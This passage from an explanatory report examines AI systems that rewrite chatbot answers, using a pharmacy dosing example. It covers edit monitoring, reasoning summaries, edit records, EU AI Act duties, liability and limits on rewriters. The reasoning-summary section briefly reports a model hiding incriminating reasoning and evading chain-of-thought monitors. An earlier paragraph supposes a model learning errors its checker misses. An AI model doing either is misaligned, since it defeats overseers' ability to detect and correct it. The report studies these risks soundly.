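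The count is only useful if it leaves out routine changes. A plain-language rewriter changes almost every answer, so its raw edit rate would stay near 100% whatever the model wrote. For the pharmacy, the count would need to include only edits that change a number, a condition, a claim or a piece of advice. Some designs supply this information with little extra work. The router in Campbell and colleagues' system already sorts answers by kind of harm, so the operator could count the answers of each kind.

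The kind of edit can also suggest a cause. If most of the new edits correct doses, someone should check whether the upstream model is still receiving the right leaflets. If nearly all of them are in Spanish, the upstream model may have a problem with Spanish.

The edit rate can rise because the upstream model is getting worse or because the rewriter has changed, for example if an update made it too strict. The operator can check for a change in the rewriter by sending it the same few thousand stored original answers every day. Those answers never change, so a lasting change in how many of them the rewriter edits must come from the rewriter.

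A falling edit rate is harder to interpret because it can mean that the upstream model has improved or that the rewriter is missing more faulty answers. Suppose the rate drops from 6.3% back to 2.8%. If the upstream model has recovered, about 2 faulty answers in 1,000 reach users. But if 6% of the original answers are still faulty and a bad update has left the rewriter editing only about 31% of those, about 40 faulty answers in 1,000 reach users.

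The stored originals would reveal a bad update to the rewriter, but not every cause of a fall in how often it intervenes. Customers may have started asking easier questions. If the operator trains the upstream model with a penalty each time the rewriter intervenes, the model may also have learned to make mistakes that the rewriter doesn't notice. To find out whether mistakes are getting through, people have to read answers that the rewriter left alone. A sample of 300 of these would contain about 12 faulty answers if 40 in 1,000 were faulty, and probably one or none if only 2 in 1,000 were.

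Reading unedited answers is necessary even when the edit rate is steady, because the rate reflects only the faults that the rewriter reacts to. For example, if the AI model and the rewriter make the same mistake about aspirin, the rewriter won't correct it and no edit will be recorded.

### Reasoning summaries

The most widely deployed component similar to a rewriter is probably the one that summarises a model's reasoning. Many current models write a long "chain of thought" before they answer, in which they try approaches and check results. The leading American companies offer customers a summary of this text instead of the text itself, and send the final answer unchanged.

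At Anthropic, a separate model writes the summary of a model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, no setting returns the raw reasoning, and the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, omit even the summary unless the developer asks for it. Anthropic sends the developer the full reasoning in encrypted form, and its servers decrypt it when the developer sends it back. The model can therefore continue from its own words, but it never receives the summary, so a user who asks about a phrase in the summary may be asking about something the model never wrote.

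An earlier version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking* documentation stated that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning and that Claude 4 models returned summaries. The system card for the first Claude 4 models, quoted in the forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, said that a smaller model wrote the summaries and that only about 5% of reasoning was long enough to need one. Cards for some later models omitted this statement. People in the discussion then disagreed about whether they were reading Claude's raw reasoning or another model's version of it, because both read naturally.

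OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning and provides summaries on request. Its developer guide refers to a "summarizer" with settings such as "concise" and "detailed", but doesn't identify the model behind it. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, in which developers pay for all of the model's reasoning but receive only a summary. Google doesn't say what kind of model writes the summary, but advises developers to read the summaries carefully when a model gives unexpected results.

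The companies can still monitor the raw text. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra states that the company monitors the model's full work internally, including its chain of thought. A parallel system checks for misbehaviour whenever customers use the model with tools. OpenAI had already described monitoring reasoning in a live product when it released GPT-5, and AEI's *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025) called this the first such statement by a leading developer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published tests comparing monitors with and without access to the reasoning. These tests show that the companies use raw reasoning in evaluations, but they are weaker evidence about what the companies monitor in live products.

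As with answers, developers can have a monitor read a model's reasoning before or after it is summarised. A monitor that reads only summaries would miss whatever the summariser leaves out, and the loss could be large. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and final outputs.

Even the raw reasoning is incomplete evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that readable reasoning doesn't guarantee that a monitor can detect bad behaviour from it. In one of their tests, on reasoning about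 security flaws, a monitor that had the correct answer still did no better than always giving the most common verdict. When a model silently overrides a claim, its reasoning may look responsible or not mention the change.

### Why companies summarise

One reason is readability. According to OpenAI's guide, a model's reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Even short reasoning can be hard to follow. Davies and Bearman mention an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents that printed "plain-language interpretations" next to the agents' original reasoning. Few readers would want to work through the originals, but anyone who doubted an interpretation could check it against the original.

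Companies also want to stop competitors from copying their models. A competitor could train a cheaper model on the raw reasoning and gain much of the original's skill. Anthropic's documentation gives only "preventing misuse" as the reason for summaries. Davies and Bearman note that raw reasoning can also contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer.

Hiding a model's raw reasoning from users can even help with monitoring. If users read it, the company would have a reason to train the model to keep its reasoning polite and acceptable. The blog post *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* explains that OpenAI feared such training would teach the model to keep its bad intentions but stop writing them down. If users see a summary instead, the company can leave the reasoning unpolished for its monitors. Rewriting answers could help in a similar way if the operator kept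 and monitored the originals.

### What readers lose

The same post objects that users and outside auditors lose a way to check an answer, and that when it was published, no tools existed to test whether a summary matches the full reasoning. In an invented example, the pharmacy's upstream model reasons, "The leaflet gives a limit of four. There may be a lower limit for liver disease, but that page is missing. I'll answer four." A summary might read, "I checked the leaflet for the daily limit." A customer with liver disease would not learn from this that the relevant page was missing.

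The best direct comparison comes from Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They used DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model whose full reasoning is available, and had GPT-4o-mini summarise it. Each participant judged whether R1 had answered eight hard science and mathematics problems correctly. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each of these groups had about 25 people:

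| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Overall, people judged answers slightly better with the full reasoning than with the summary, but only because they accepted more right answers. The full reasoning did not help them catch wrong ones. People who read the summary accepted slightly fewer wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 of these, so the difference is about three judgements and could easily be chance.

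According to the paper's abstract, reasoning makes people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is correct. For the full reasoning, the table supports this only when the answer is right. People accepted wrong answers about as often with the full reasoning as with no explanation. An explanation that gave only arguments for the answer did raise acceptance of wrong answers, to 58%.

The study chose people who could not check the answers, and experts might get more from the full text. The results for people with some knowledge are mixed. Participants who thought they might solve a problem given time judged 61.7% of answers correctly with the full reasoning and 51.8% with the summary. Those who said they already knew the answer did better with the summary (79.2%, compared with 63.6%), though these groups were even smaller.

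Other studies suggest that tidy reasoning can please readers without helping them. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) showed 50 people six formats of reasoning, some with an inserted error. People preferred formats organised into plans or smaller problems, but plain step-by-step reasoning was better for finding the errors. None of the formats was a summary of hidden reasoning, so the result applies to summaries only indirectly. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who trusted the model more found fewer flaws in its reasoning, and they seldom noticed when a step was missing. This is a concern for summaries, which necessarily leave steps out.

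The evidence that summaries make errors harder for ordinary users to catch is weak. Losing the full reasoning more clearly hurts outside testers, who have the skill to use it and may not even receive a summary. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cyberattack tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing, according to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

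Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give raw reasoning to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and independent evaluators, under agreed terms. This would keep summaries for the public and limit the risk of copying. The approach has worked on a small scale. In early 2026, several developers shared raw reasoning from their internal models with the evaluation group METR for a pilot risk assessment.

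## Records of what the user saw, and who is responsible

A customer of the pharmacy chain takes a fifth painkiller tablet one evening and ends up in hospital. She says the chatbot told her she could. The chain asks the vendor of its upstream model for the conversation log, which contains the correct limit of four tablets in 24 hours. Her account and the log may both be accurate, because the vendor logged the original answer and she read the displayed answer, in which the rewriter could have changed "four" to "5".

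### What each stored version proves

The vendor's log might seem to clear the pharmacy chain, but it clears only the upstream model. Each kind of evidence settles a different part of the dispute:

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer only | The upstream model gave the right limit | What the customer read |
| Displayed answer only | The customer received a limit of five | Which model made the mistake |
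| Both answers, without version details | The rewriter changed four to five | Whether an update, an instruction or chance caused the change |
| The customer's screenshot | What her screen showed, if the image is genuine | Which model made the mistake |

A chain that kept only the original answer might try to recover the displayed one by running the original through the rewriter again. This seldom proves what the customer saw, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the rewriter makes this mistake once in 200 attempts, 100 reruns have only about a 39% chance of producing it at least once. A rerun that did produce it would show only that the customer could have received it. The chain would also need the version of the rewriter that was running that evening, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

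### What an edit record should contain

An edit record is a stored entry that links the original answer, the displayed answer and the versions of the components that produced them. To settle the tablet dispute, it would need these details:

| Entry | In the customer's case |
|---|---|
| An identifier shared by all components | One code for the whole exchange |
| What the upstream model received | Her question, the earlier conversation and the leaflet |
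| The original answer | "Do not take more than four tablets in 24 hours" |
| The gate's decision | Send to the rewriter |
| The rewriter's output | "You can take up to 5 tablets in 24 hours" |
| The version and settings of each component | Model names, instructions and temperature |
| All text sent to the app, with times | The answer, plus any text that the app later replaced |
| Confirmation of display | A message from the app that the answer appeared in full |

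The gate's decision is worth recording even when the model's answer and the answer the user saw are identical. Without it, the records would not show whether the gate let the answer through, the rewriter left it unchanged, or the rewriter was down and the system sent the original.

The chain's servers can record what they sent, but only the app can report what it put on the screen. A lost connection might cut the answer off after "You can take up to 4 tablets". The app could calculate a hash of the text it displayed, a short code that changes if even one character does, and send it back. If it matches the hash of the stored answer, the app displayed that answer in full, although the customer may not have read all of it.

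Some products display text before they have finished checking it. Microsoft advises developers who use its asynchronous filter to remove text from the screen if the filter flags it late. A record of the final screen would then omit words that the user had already seen. Microsoft's filter sends character positions with its verdicts, so an operator could store these with the time of removal and later work out which words were visible. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes a gateway that, by default, withholds a streamed answer until the check is complete. The problem arises there only if the operator changes this default to let the text through and run the check in an audit mode.

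Storing both versions takes little space. A 300-token answer is about 1,200 characters long, so two versions of 100,000 answers a day take up about 240 megabytes, or less than 90 gigabytes a year. The leaflets need little extra space if the chain stores each edition once and records which one the model received.

The operator writes these records and may later rely on them in court, so the customer could reasonably ask whether anyone has altered them. As a precaution, the operator can send a daily hash of all the records to an outside timestamping service. If someone later changed a record, a new hash of the same records would no longer match the timestamped one.

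### What current products keep

NVIDIA, Amazon and Google offer tools for checking AI answers, and none of these tools keeps the full text by default. NVIDIA's toolkit can record each request, a feature called tracing, but tracing is off by default. If an operator turns it on, the toolkit records timings, model names and each safety check's decisions, but not the text.

Recording text requires a second setting, which NVIDIA's *Capturing Prompt and Response Content* describes as experimental. With both settings on, the toolkit comes close to producing an edit record, because it stores the upstream model's raw response separately from the text it returned to the application. It also records every model call that a safety check makes, which would include calls to a rewriter.

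Even then, records can be incomplete or missing. If the user stops a streamed answer halfway, the toolkit keeps the part it delivered but not the upstream model's unfinished response, so the operator may have no original to compare it with. If the developer forgets to connect a recording system, the toolkit discards everything without an error message.

On Amazon's Bedrock service, operators also have to turn on logging of requests and responses. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* says that the logs cover only calls made through one of the service's access points. An operator that switched to another access point could unintentionally stop collecting logs.

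Bedrock can also mask personal details, for example by replacing a name with "{NAME}". According to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, the log always keeps the user's request unmasked. Neither guide specifies which version of a masked answer goes into the log, so an operator should test this before relying on the log as evidence.

Google's equivalent is Model Armor. Its audit logs record who used the service and when, but not the text it checked. Google Cloud's *Configure logging* explains how to record the full text, but recommends against doing so in a live product unless the logs go to a store with strict access controls. An operator can attach its own identifier to link the check on a question with the check on the answer. Without one, investigators may have to work out which records belong together. In Gemini Enterprise, Model Armor's logs lack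 the trace identifiers that would link them directly to a request, so Google Cloud's *Correlate Model Armor logs with Gemini Enterprise logs* shows administrators how to match them.

An operator can't rely on the upstream vendor's log either. Other companies' software calls OpenAI's models through its API, and OpenAI normally keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse of that API for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their text excluded from those logs. If the pharmacy's customer complained six weeks later, the log with the correct limit would probably be gone.

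Vendors differ on how much customer data they need to keep. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described a new OpenAI system for monitoring eligible business customers without retaining their data. Anthropic wanted logs to catch attacks spread over several requests. Both policies serve the vendor's own security, and a vendor's log would not contain the pharmacy's edits unless that vendor also ran the rewriter.

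### Logging under the EU AI Act

The logging rule in *Article 12* of the EU's AI Act covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use.

Article 12 does not expressly require anyone to keep the answer the user saw. Its only detailed list of what to record, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces in full, applies to systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The Act doesn't support the claim in BAUER GROUP's unfinished compliance notes, *Record-Keeping*, that this list is the minimum for every high-risk system.

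A regulator could still argue that a log is inadequate if it cannot show that a patient read "5" instead of "4", because such a log does not help anyone identify the risk. An operator could reply that the time and type of each edit are enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a record of inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough where people and AI share the work. Many failures there come from unclear roles or poor oversight. If a doctor approves a clinic chatbot's advice, for instance, an edit record would not show whether the doctor saw the original answer or only the rewritten one.

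Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. A "provider" is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A "deployer" is the organisation that uses it. If only the rewriter's vendor holds the rewriter's logs, the pharmacy may have no duty to keep them.

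None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. Software that calculates a dose for an individual patient could count as a medical device, but a chatbot that only repeats leaflets may never count as high-risk.

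### When adding a rewriter makes the operator a provider

Adding a rewriter could give an operator more duties under the AI Act. Under Article 25, an operator becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A substantial modification is one that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. If a hospital bought a high-risk chatbot and added a rewriter, the rewriter might well count as a substantial modification, because the seller would have assessed only the unedited answers.

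The European Union's July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets out how the two companies must then cooperate. The seller would no longer be the provider of that system but would have to give the hospital technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. A seller can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

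The hospital would also need a written agreement with the rewriter's vendor covering the information and access the hospital requires. Free, open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models, so an operator that used a free open-weight chat model as its rewriter might still need an agreement with the model's developer.

The amendment also affects whether a rewriter inside a regulated product counts as a safety component. AI used only for user assistance or convenience does not count, unless its failure "would endanger health and safety". A plain-language rewriter seems to fit the description of user assistance, but one that can change four tablets to five also seems to fall under the exception.

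### Health and financial records

Older laws on health and financial records were not written with rewriters in mind, and their requirements differ. In the United States, the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires most pharmacies to have ways to "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic patient information. A log showing that the customer used the chatbot at 9.14 p.m. might satisfy this requirement without containing either version of the answer. If the chain uses the conversation to make decisions about her care, she may have a right to see it, but only if the chain kept it.

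Financial rules come closer to requiring firms to keep the displayed answer. Under Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, stockbroking firms must keep, for at least three years, copies of the business communications they send. If a broker's chatbot answered a client's question about a fund, the displayed answer would be the communication the firm sent, so a broker that kept only the original, unrewritten answers could break the rule. The rule also covers internal communications, but it is unclear whether text that passes from one model to another counts as one.

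### Who answers for the mistake

The customer's dispute is mainly with the pharmacy, which gave her the advice. The closest well-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that travellers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after the trip. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars.

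The tribunal considered what the airline had told its customer, not which software had produced the words. The same reasoning would make the pharmacy responsible for "5 tablets", even if its upstream model had written "four". But the decision does not bind other courts, and no court appears to have ruled on an answer that a second model rewrote.

The pharmacy might then try to recover its losses from a vendor. The edit record would help it decide which one:

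| What the edit record shows | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|
| Both answers allow five tablets | The upstream vendor, or the operator if it supplied the wrong leaflet |
| The rewriter changed four to five after an unannounced update | The rewriter's vendor |
| The rewriter changed four to five after its vendor had warned against medical use | The operator |
| The rewriter's output was correct, but the app cut it short | The operator |

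Software vendors often limit their liability by contract, so the pharmacy could bear most of the cost of a mistake that the rewriter's vendor caused.

A technical division of work does not settle who is responsible. The documentation for Bifrost, a gateway that can use Model Armor, says that Google owns the template containing the filter's rules, while Bifrost controls when the filter is called and then blocks or rewrites the answer. This helps an engineer locate a fault, but a court would also want to know who chose the rules, who tested the combination and what each company had promised.

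An injured customer may be able to sue a vendor directly. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including one against Google as the maker of a component of the product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claims. A similar claim could name the vendor of a rewriter. The model's vendor would have a good defence if it could show that the model's answer was right before it was rewritten, which is another reason for that vendor to want the original output kept.

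Missing records may also count against a company. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and allows claims against the makers of defective components. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if it doesn't, they must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. It is not yet clear when a chatbot's bad advice counts as a defect, but an operator without edit records would find it hard to argue that its product worked.

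### Full records and privacy

The strongest reason not to keep full records is that they contain private information. Someone who steals either the original or the rewritten answers learns most of what was in the conversation, so keeping both less than doubles the harm of a leak. The added risk comes mainly from what the rewriter removed. If it removes patients' names, for example, a thief could still find them in a log of the original answers. If a separate company does the rewriting, it may also keep its own copy, giving attackers another target.

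The bankruptcy of Character.AI shows that a chat archive can outlast the company that collected it. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that the company stores every exchange between its users and their characters, and that some of these conversations continue for months. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026 and planned to sell its assets. The attorneys general are trying to block the sale of ordinary chat logs, but records of a rewriting layer's edits would raise the same problem.

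The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a community digest of press reports, the company responded that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer the data. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

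In November, attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C. opposed the sale of Character.AI's chat archive. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reported that the archive was due to be auctioned on 1 December and included the chats of 2.1 million minors. The only bidder named by then had existed for one day when the company chose it. Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, quoted Maryland's attorney general as saying that children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears".

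Chats like these have also been evidence against the company. The complaint in the Garcia case quoted the boy's conversations with a character, and without a copy of them his mother would have had much more trouble showing what he had read. Deleting everything quickly would protect users from a leak or a sale, but it would also destroy evidence they might need to hold the operator responsible.

Operators do not always control when they delete text. OpenAI makes an exception to its 30-day limit when the law requires it to keep text longer. In May 2025, the court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Users who had deleted their chats could not opt out.

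An operator can reduce the conflict by keeping different records for different lengths of time. An injured person in England usually has three years to sue, so the pharmacy has good reason to keep full records of answers about doses for that long. The AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems would be too short for many claims. The pharmacy could delete chats about opening hours after a few weeks. GOV.UK Chat's single period of 12 months is simpler to run, but it means keeping questions about bin collections for as long as questions about disability benefits.

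When the operator deletes the text, it could keep the hashes, the component versions and the gate's decision. If the customer had saved a copy of the answer, the operator could hash it and check whether the result matched the stored hash. Anyone with the hashes could test guesses at short, predictable answers, so the operator should include a secret key when calculating them. This method works only if customers can download their conversations exactly as displayed. A screenshot would be less useful because someone would have to retype the text exactly.

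### Telling users about the edit

The AI Act requires chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but does not require them to disclose that a second model has edited the answer. It also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for this marking. The mark shows that a machine produced the text, which is true whether or not a rewriter has edited it. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission has published draft guidelines on these duties. The final version could address products that combine several models.

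There is a good case for telling users anyway. If the customer in hospital did not know that an original answer existed, she could not have asked for it and would have had no reason to suspect that the correct limit was in a log. One sentence near the chat window would be enough: "A second AI system rewrites our answers in plain language and can make mistakes."

An "edited" label on every answer would be less useful. The pharmacy's rewriter changes nearly every answer, so customers would soon stop noticing the label. It could even increase their trust if they took it to mean that someone had checked the facts.

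For a plain-language rewriter, the best disclosure is probably a link to the original wording. Someone surprised by "You can take up to 5 tablets" could open the original and see "four". Most customers would never use the link, but a pharmacist, a carer or a relative might. A product whose rewriter removes dangerous instructions shouldn't link to the original, but the operator could let users ask a person to review the removal.

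A notice might not protect the operator from a claim. In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*, partly because ChatGPT had warned its user that it could be wrong. But that user, a journalist, had not believed the false statement. In the Air Canada case, the chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct policy, and the tribunal saw no reason why the passenger should have known to trust one part of the airline's website over another. A pharmacy that linked to the original answer could lose in the same way if it argued that a customer should have clicked the link.

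## Limiting a rewriter, or doing without one

An operator can limit what a rewriter changes, check each rewrite before users see it, or instead use a safeguard that never edits a finished answer. Every limit blocks some useful edits, so the right limits depend on the rewriter's purpose.

### Limits on what it may change

*POaaS* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewriter with several such limits. It edits a user's question before a small model on a phone or laptop answers it. One specialist model fixes typos, another rephrases the question and a third adds background facts. The system is only an analogy because it edits questions rather than answers, but an operator could apply the same limits to answers.

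The first way to limit a rewriter is to add a gate that sends it only the questions that need work. Simple rules score each question for typos, completeness, fluency and clarity, and a question that scores well on all four reaches the model unchanged. The rules don't use a language model, so they take almost no compute, but they detect only surface faults. A similar gate could pick out hard-to-read answers for a plain-language rewriter, but it would score "You can take up to 14 tablets" as perfectly readable.

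If the gate calls for an edit, a program measures how far the new version has drifted from the original:

drift = 1 − similarity

Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many characters, short letter sequences and words the two versions share. The system rejects a typo correction if its drift exceeds 0.15 and a paraphrase if its drift exceeds 0.08, with some leeway for badly written questions. These limits prevent wholesale rewriting, but the similarity score is a poor guide to meaning, as were the similarity measures in DELEGATE-52. In the pharmacy's sentence, changing "four" to "fourteen" gives a drift of about 0.1, while the correct plain-language version gives about 0.4. The typo limit would therefore allow the dangerous change and reject the correct version.

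Locking numbers and names helps more. Shim and colleagues' program lists the numbers, quotations, web addresses and likely names in the original and checks how many survive. Losing items only raises the drift score, and only when fewer than 80% of them survive. A rewrite that loses the original's only number has 0.2 added to its score, which is enough for rejection, but one that loses one number out of five has nothing added. The protection is therefore weakest in answers full of figures, such as a dosing schedule.

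For medicines, a lock should reject any rewrite that adds or removes a number, and it has to treat "four" and "4" as the same. The published program looks for digits, so it would protect "24" in the pharmacy's sentence but not "four". A strict lock would also reject helpful changes, such as converting "1,000 mg" to "1 g" or explaining that 24 hours means "from 8 a.m. to 8 a.m. the next day".

Shim and colleagues also reject any question that grows to more than 2.4 times its original length. A cap like this stops a rewriter from padding an answer or adding a section of advertising. It also blocks some good edits, since explaining a term in plain language often takes extra words. Aligner more than tripled the average length of Claude 2's answers, so this cap would have blocked many of its corrections. A maximum length also doesn't stop a rewriter from dropping warnings. The operator would need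 a minimum length or a lock for that.

With all its limits in place, the system raised the average accuracy of two small models by 2.3 and 1.4 percentage points and added about a second per question. The team tested the system without each specialist model, but not without each limit, so it is unclear how much the limits contributed.

### Edits confined to marked words

Most rewriters regenerate the whole answer, which can introduce errors into passages that needed no change. A system can avoid this by marking the words to be changed and leaving the rest alone.

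Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, did this with LLaDA-Guard, a safety classifier built on a model that fills in blanks anywhere in a text. To find the harmful words, it hides one token at a time and recalculates how unsafe the text seems. If *s* is the original score and *s*<sub>−*i*</sub> the score with token *i* hidden, that token's contribution is

Δ<sub>*i*</sub> = *s* − *s*<sub>−*i*</sub>

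The system blanks out the tokens with the largest contributions and fills the gaps with text that fits the label "safe". It repeats this until another safety model accepts the result or it reaches a limit on the number of edits. It doesn't change any tokens outside the gaps.

As a proof of concept, the researchers tested this on users' requests. At the highest edit limit, it made 60.7% of requests safe on average, but the rate was 99% on one dataset, 55% on another and 17% on the third. Some requests are probably harmful as a whole, so changing a few words can't fix them.

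Small edits can still change a request's meaning completely. In the paper's example, "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" became "describe the best ways to understand the concept of the universe". This counted as a success because the judge checked only whether the new request was safe.

An operator with an ordinary language model could get some of the same protection by having the model return a list of replacements for a program to apply to the original. This suits a rewriter that removes insults or explains jargon, but not a translator or a plain-language rewriter that has to split long sentences and reorder them. Limits on editing can matter a lot where they suit the task, and in Guo and colleagues' system they mattered more than the gate.

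### Checking that the meaning survived

A program can check numbers, but usually only a person or another model can tell whether "try not to" means the same as "do not". *SatIR* (2026) describes a system that matches patients with clinical trials and rewrites each trial's entry requirements along the way. After each stage, the system checks that the rewrite has not reversed a requirement, dropped medical content or changed the scope of a condition. These narrow checks would also suit a medicines chatbot.

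In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite about 1,900 Reddit comments that told people they were in the wrong. The rewrites were meant to be more "receptive", meaning more willing to engage with the other person's view. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found that 97.9% of the rewrites kept the original verdict and about 40 did not.

That is a good result for a large change of tone, but the check covered only the verdict. A rewrite passed if it blamed the same person about as strongly, even if it dropped a reason or a piece of advice. The checker's instructions also allowed some softening. A medicines chatbot would need a stricter check, because softening a warning can be dangerous.

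A checker can miss the same errors that the rewriter fails to avoid. In this study both models came from the GPT-5.6 family, and the 97.9% accounts only for the changes that Luna detected. If Luna missed half of all the changes, the true figure would be about 95.8%. Using another company's model might help, but models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes.

In the aspirin example, a checker that had learned the same general warning as the rewriter might treat the reversed advice as a correction and approve it. A checker could catch the reversal without any knowledge of aspirin, just by comparing the two sentences, but models asked only to report what a text says often also draw on what they learned in training.

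An operator can reduce the effect of the checker's assumptions by having it extract facts from each version separately. For example, the checker could fill in a form for each version with the medicine, the dose, the period and whether to take it, and a program could then compare the two forms. The operator should also test the checker by planting errors in good rewrites. If it caught all 300 planted errors, its miss rate for errors of that kind would probably be below 1%, though real errors may be subtler.

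### What happens when a check fails

The operator has to decide what users see when a rewrite fails its check. Shim and colleagues' system reverts to the original text. *SatIR* retries with feedback on what went wrong, then uses a less processed version if that fails. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a riskier rule. Its system gives a rewriter up to three attempts to put a mathematical proof into a standard format. If the third attempt also fails the check, the system uses the rewrite anyway, provided its format is valid. A later stage then examines the proof, but in a chatbot the flagged text would go straight to the user.

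Retries also give bad rewrites more chances to get past the checker. Suppose a rewriter gets a difficult answer wrong every time, and the checker misses 10% of such errors. The chance that a bad version reaches the user is 10% with one attempt and about 27% with three, if the checker's misses are independent.

As in an outage, the original answer is the right fallback if the rewriter is there to improve tone or readability, but the operator has to withhold the answer if the rewriter is there to remove dangerous content.

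The rewriter could instead leave a doubtful sentence in place and add a visible warning. This prevents a silent override, although disclosure rules don't generally require such a warning, and it makes the answer longer and possibly more confusing.

*Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) compared rewriting with tagging. One model compiled background text, a verifier processed it, and another model read the result and answered questions from it. With Qwen2.5 as the reader, the answers scored 0.499 out of 1 without the verifier, 0.440 when the verifier rewrote or deleted sentences, and 0.356 when it only tagged them. With Qwen3.5, the corresponding scores were 0.480, 0.578 and 0.459. Rewriting lowered Qwen2.5's score and raised Qwen3.5's, while tagging lowered both. People may be less affected by tags than these models were, but an operator shouldn't assume that tagging is harmless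 because it leaves the text intact.

### The pharmacy's answer under these limits

The pharmacy's original sentence is "do not take more than four tablets in 24 hours unless a doctor has told you to". Suppose the chain locks every number, forbids new ones and has a checker compare the two versions. These are the six kinds of error from the earlier examples, this time assuming that each rewrite otherwise keeps the exception for people whose doctor has told them to take more:

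| Error | Does the number lock catch it? | What else could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| "24 hours" is missing | Yes | The checker |
| "24 hours" becomes "12 hours" | Yes | The checker |
| "Do not" becomes "try not to" | No | A checker told to look for weaker warnings |
| "Taking 4 tablets in 24 hours is safe" | No | A checker told to look for new claims |
| "Take 1 tablet every 3 hours" is added | Yes, because 1 and 3 are new | The checker |
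| "Don't worry about taking 4 tablets" | No | A checker told to compare the advice |

The number lock works every time on the errors it covers, regardless of what either model has learned about painkillers. The other three depend on the checker. If the rewriter dropped the exception about doctors, the number lock would miss that too, because the exception contains no number.

The chain could also lock the entire warning. This would stop all these errors, but customers would read the leaflet's wording, which the chain wanted to change. A better solution may be for a pharmacist to write a plain version of each common warning once. A program could insert the approved sentence, and the rewriter would edit only the text around it. This takes staff time and doesn't cover unusual questions, but a limit of four tablets is the same for most customers who ask.

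### Blocking the answer

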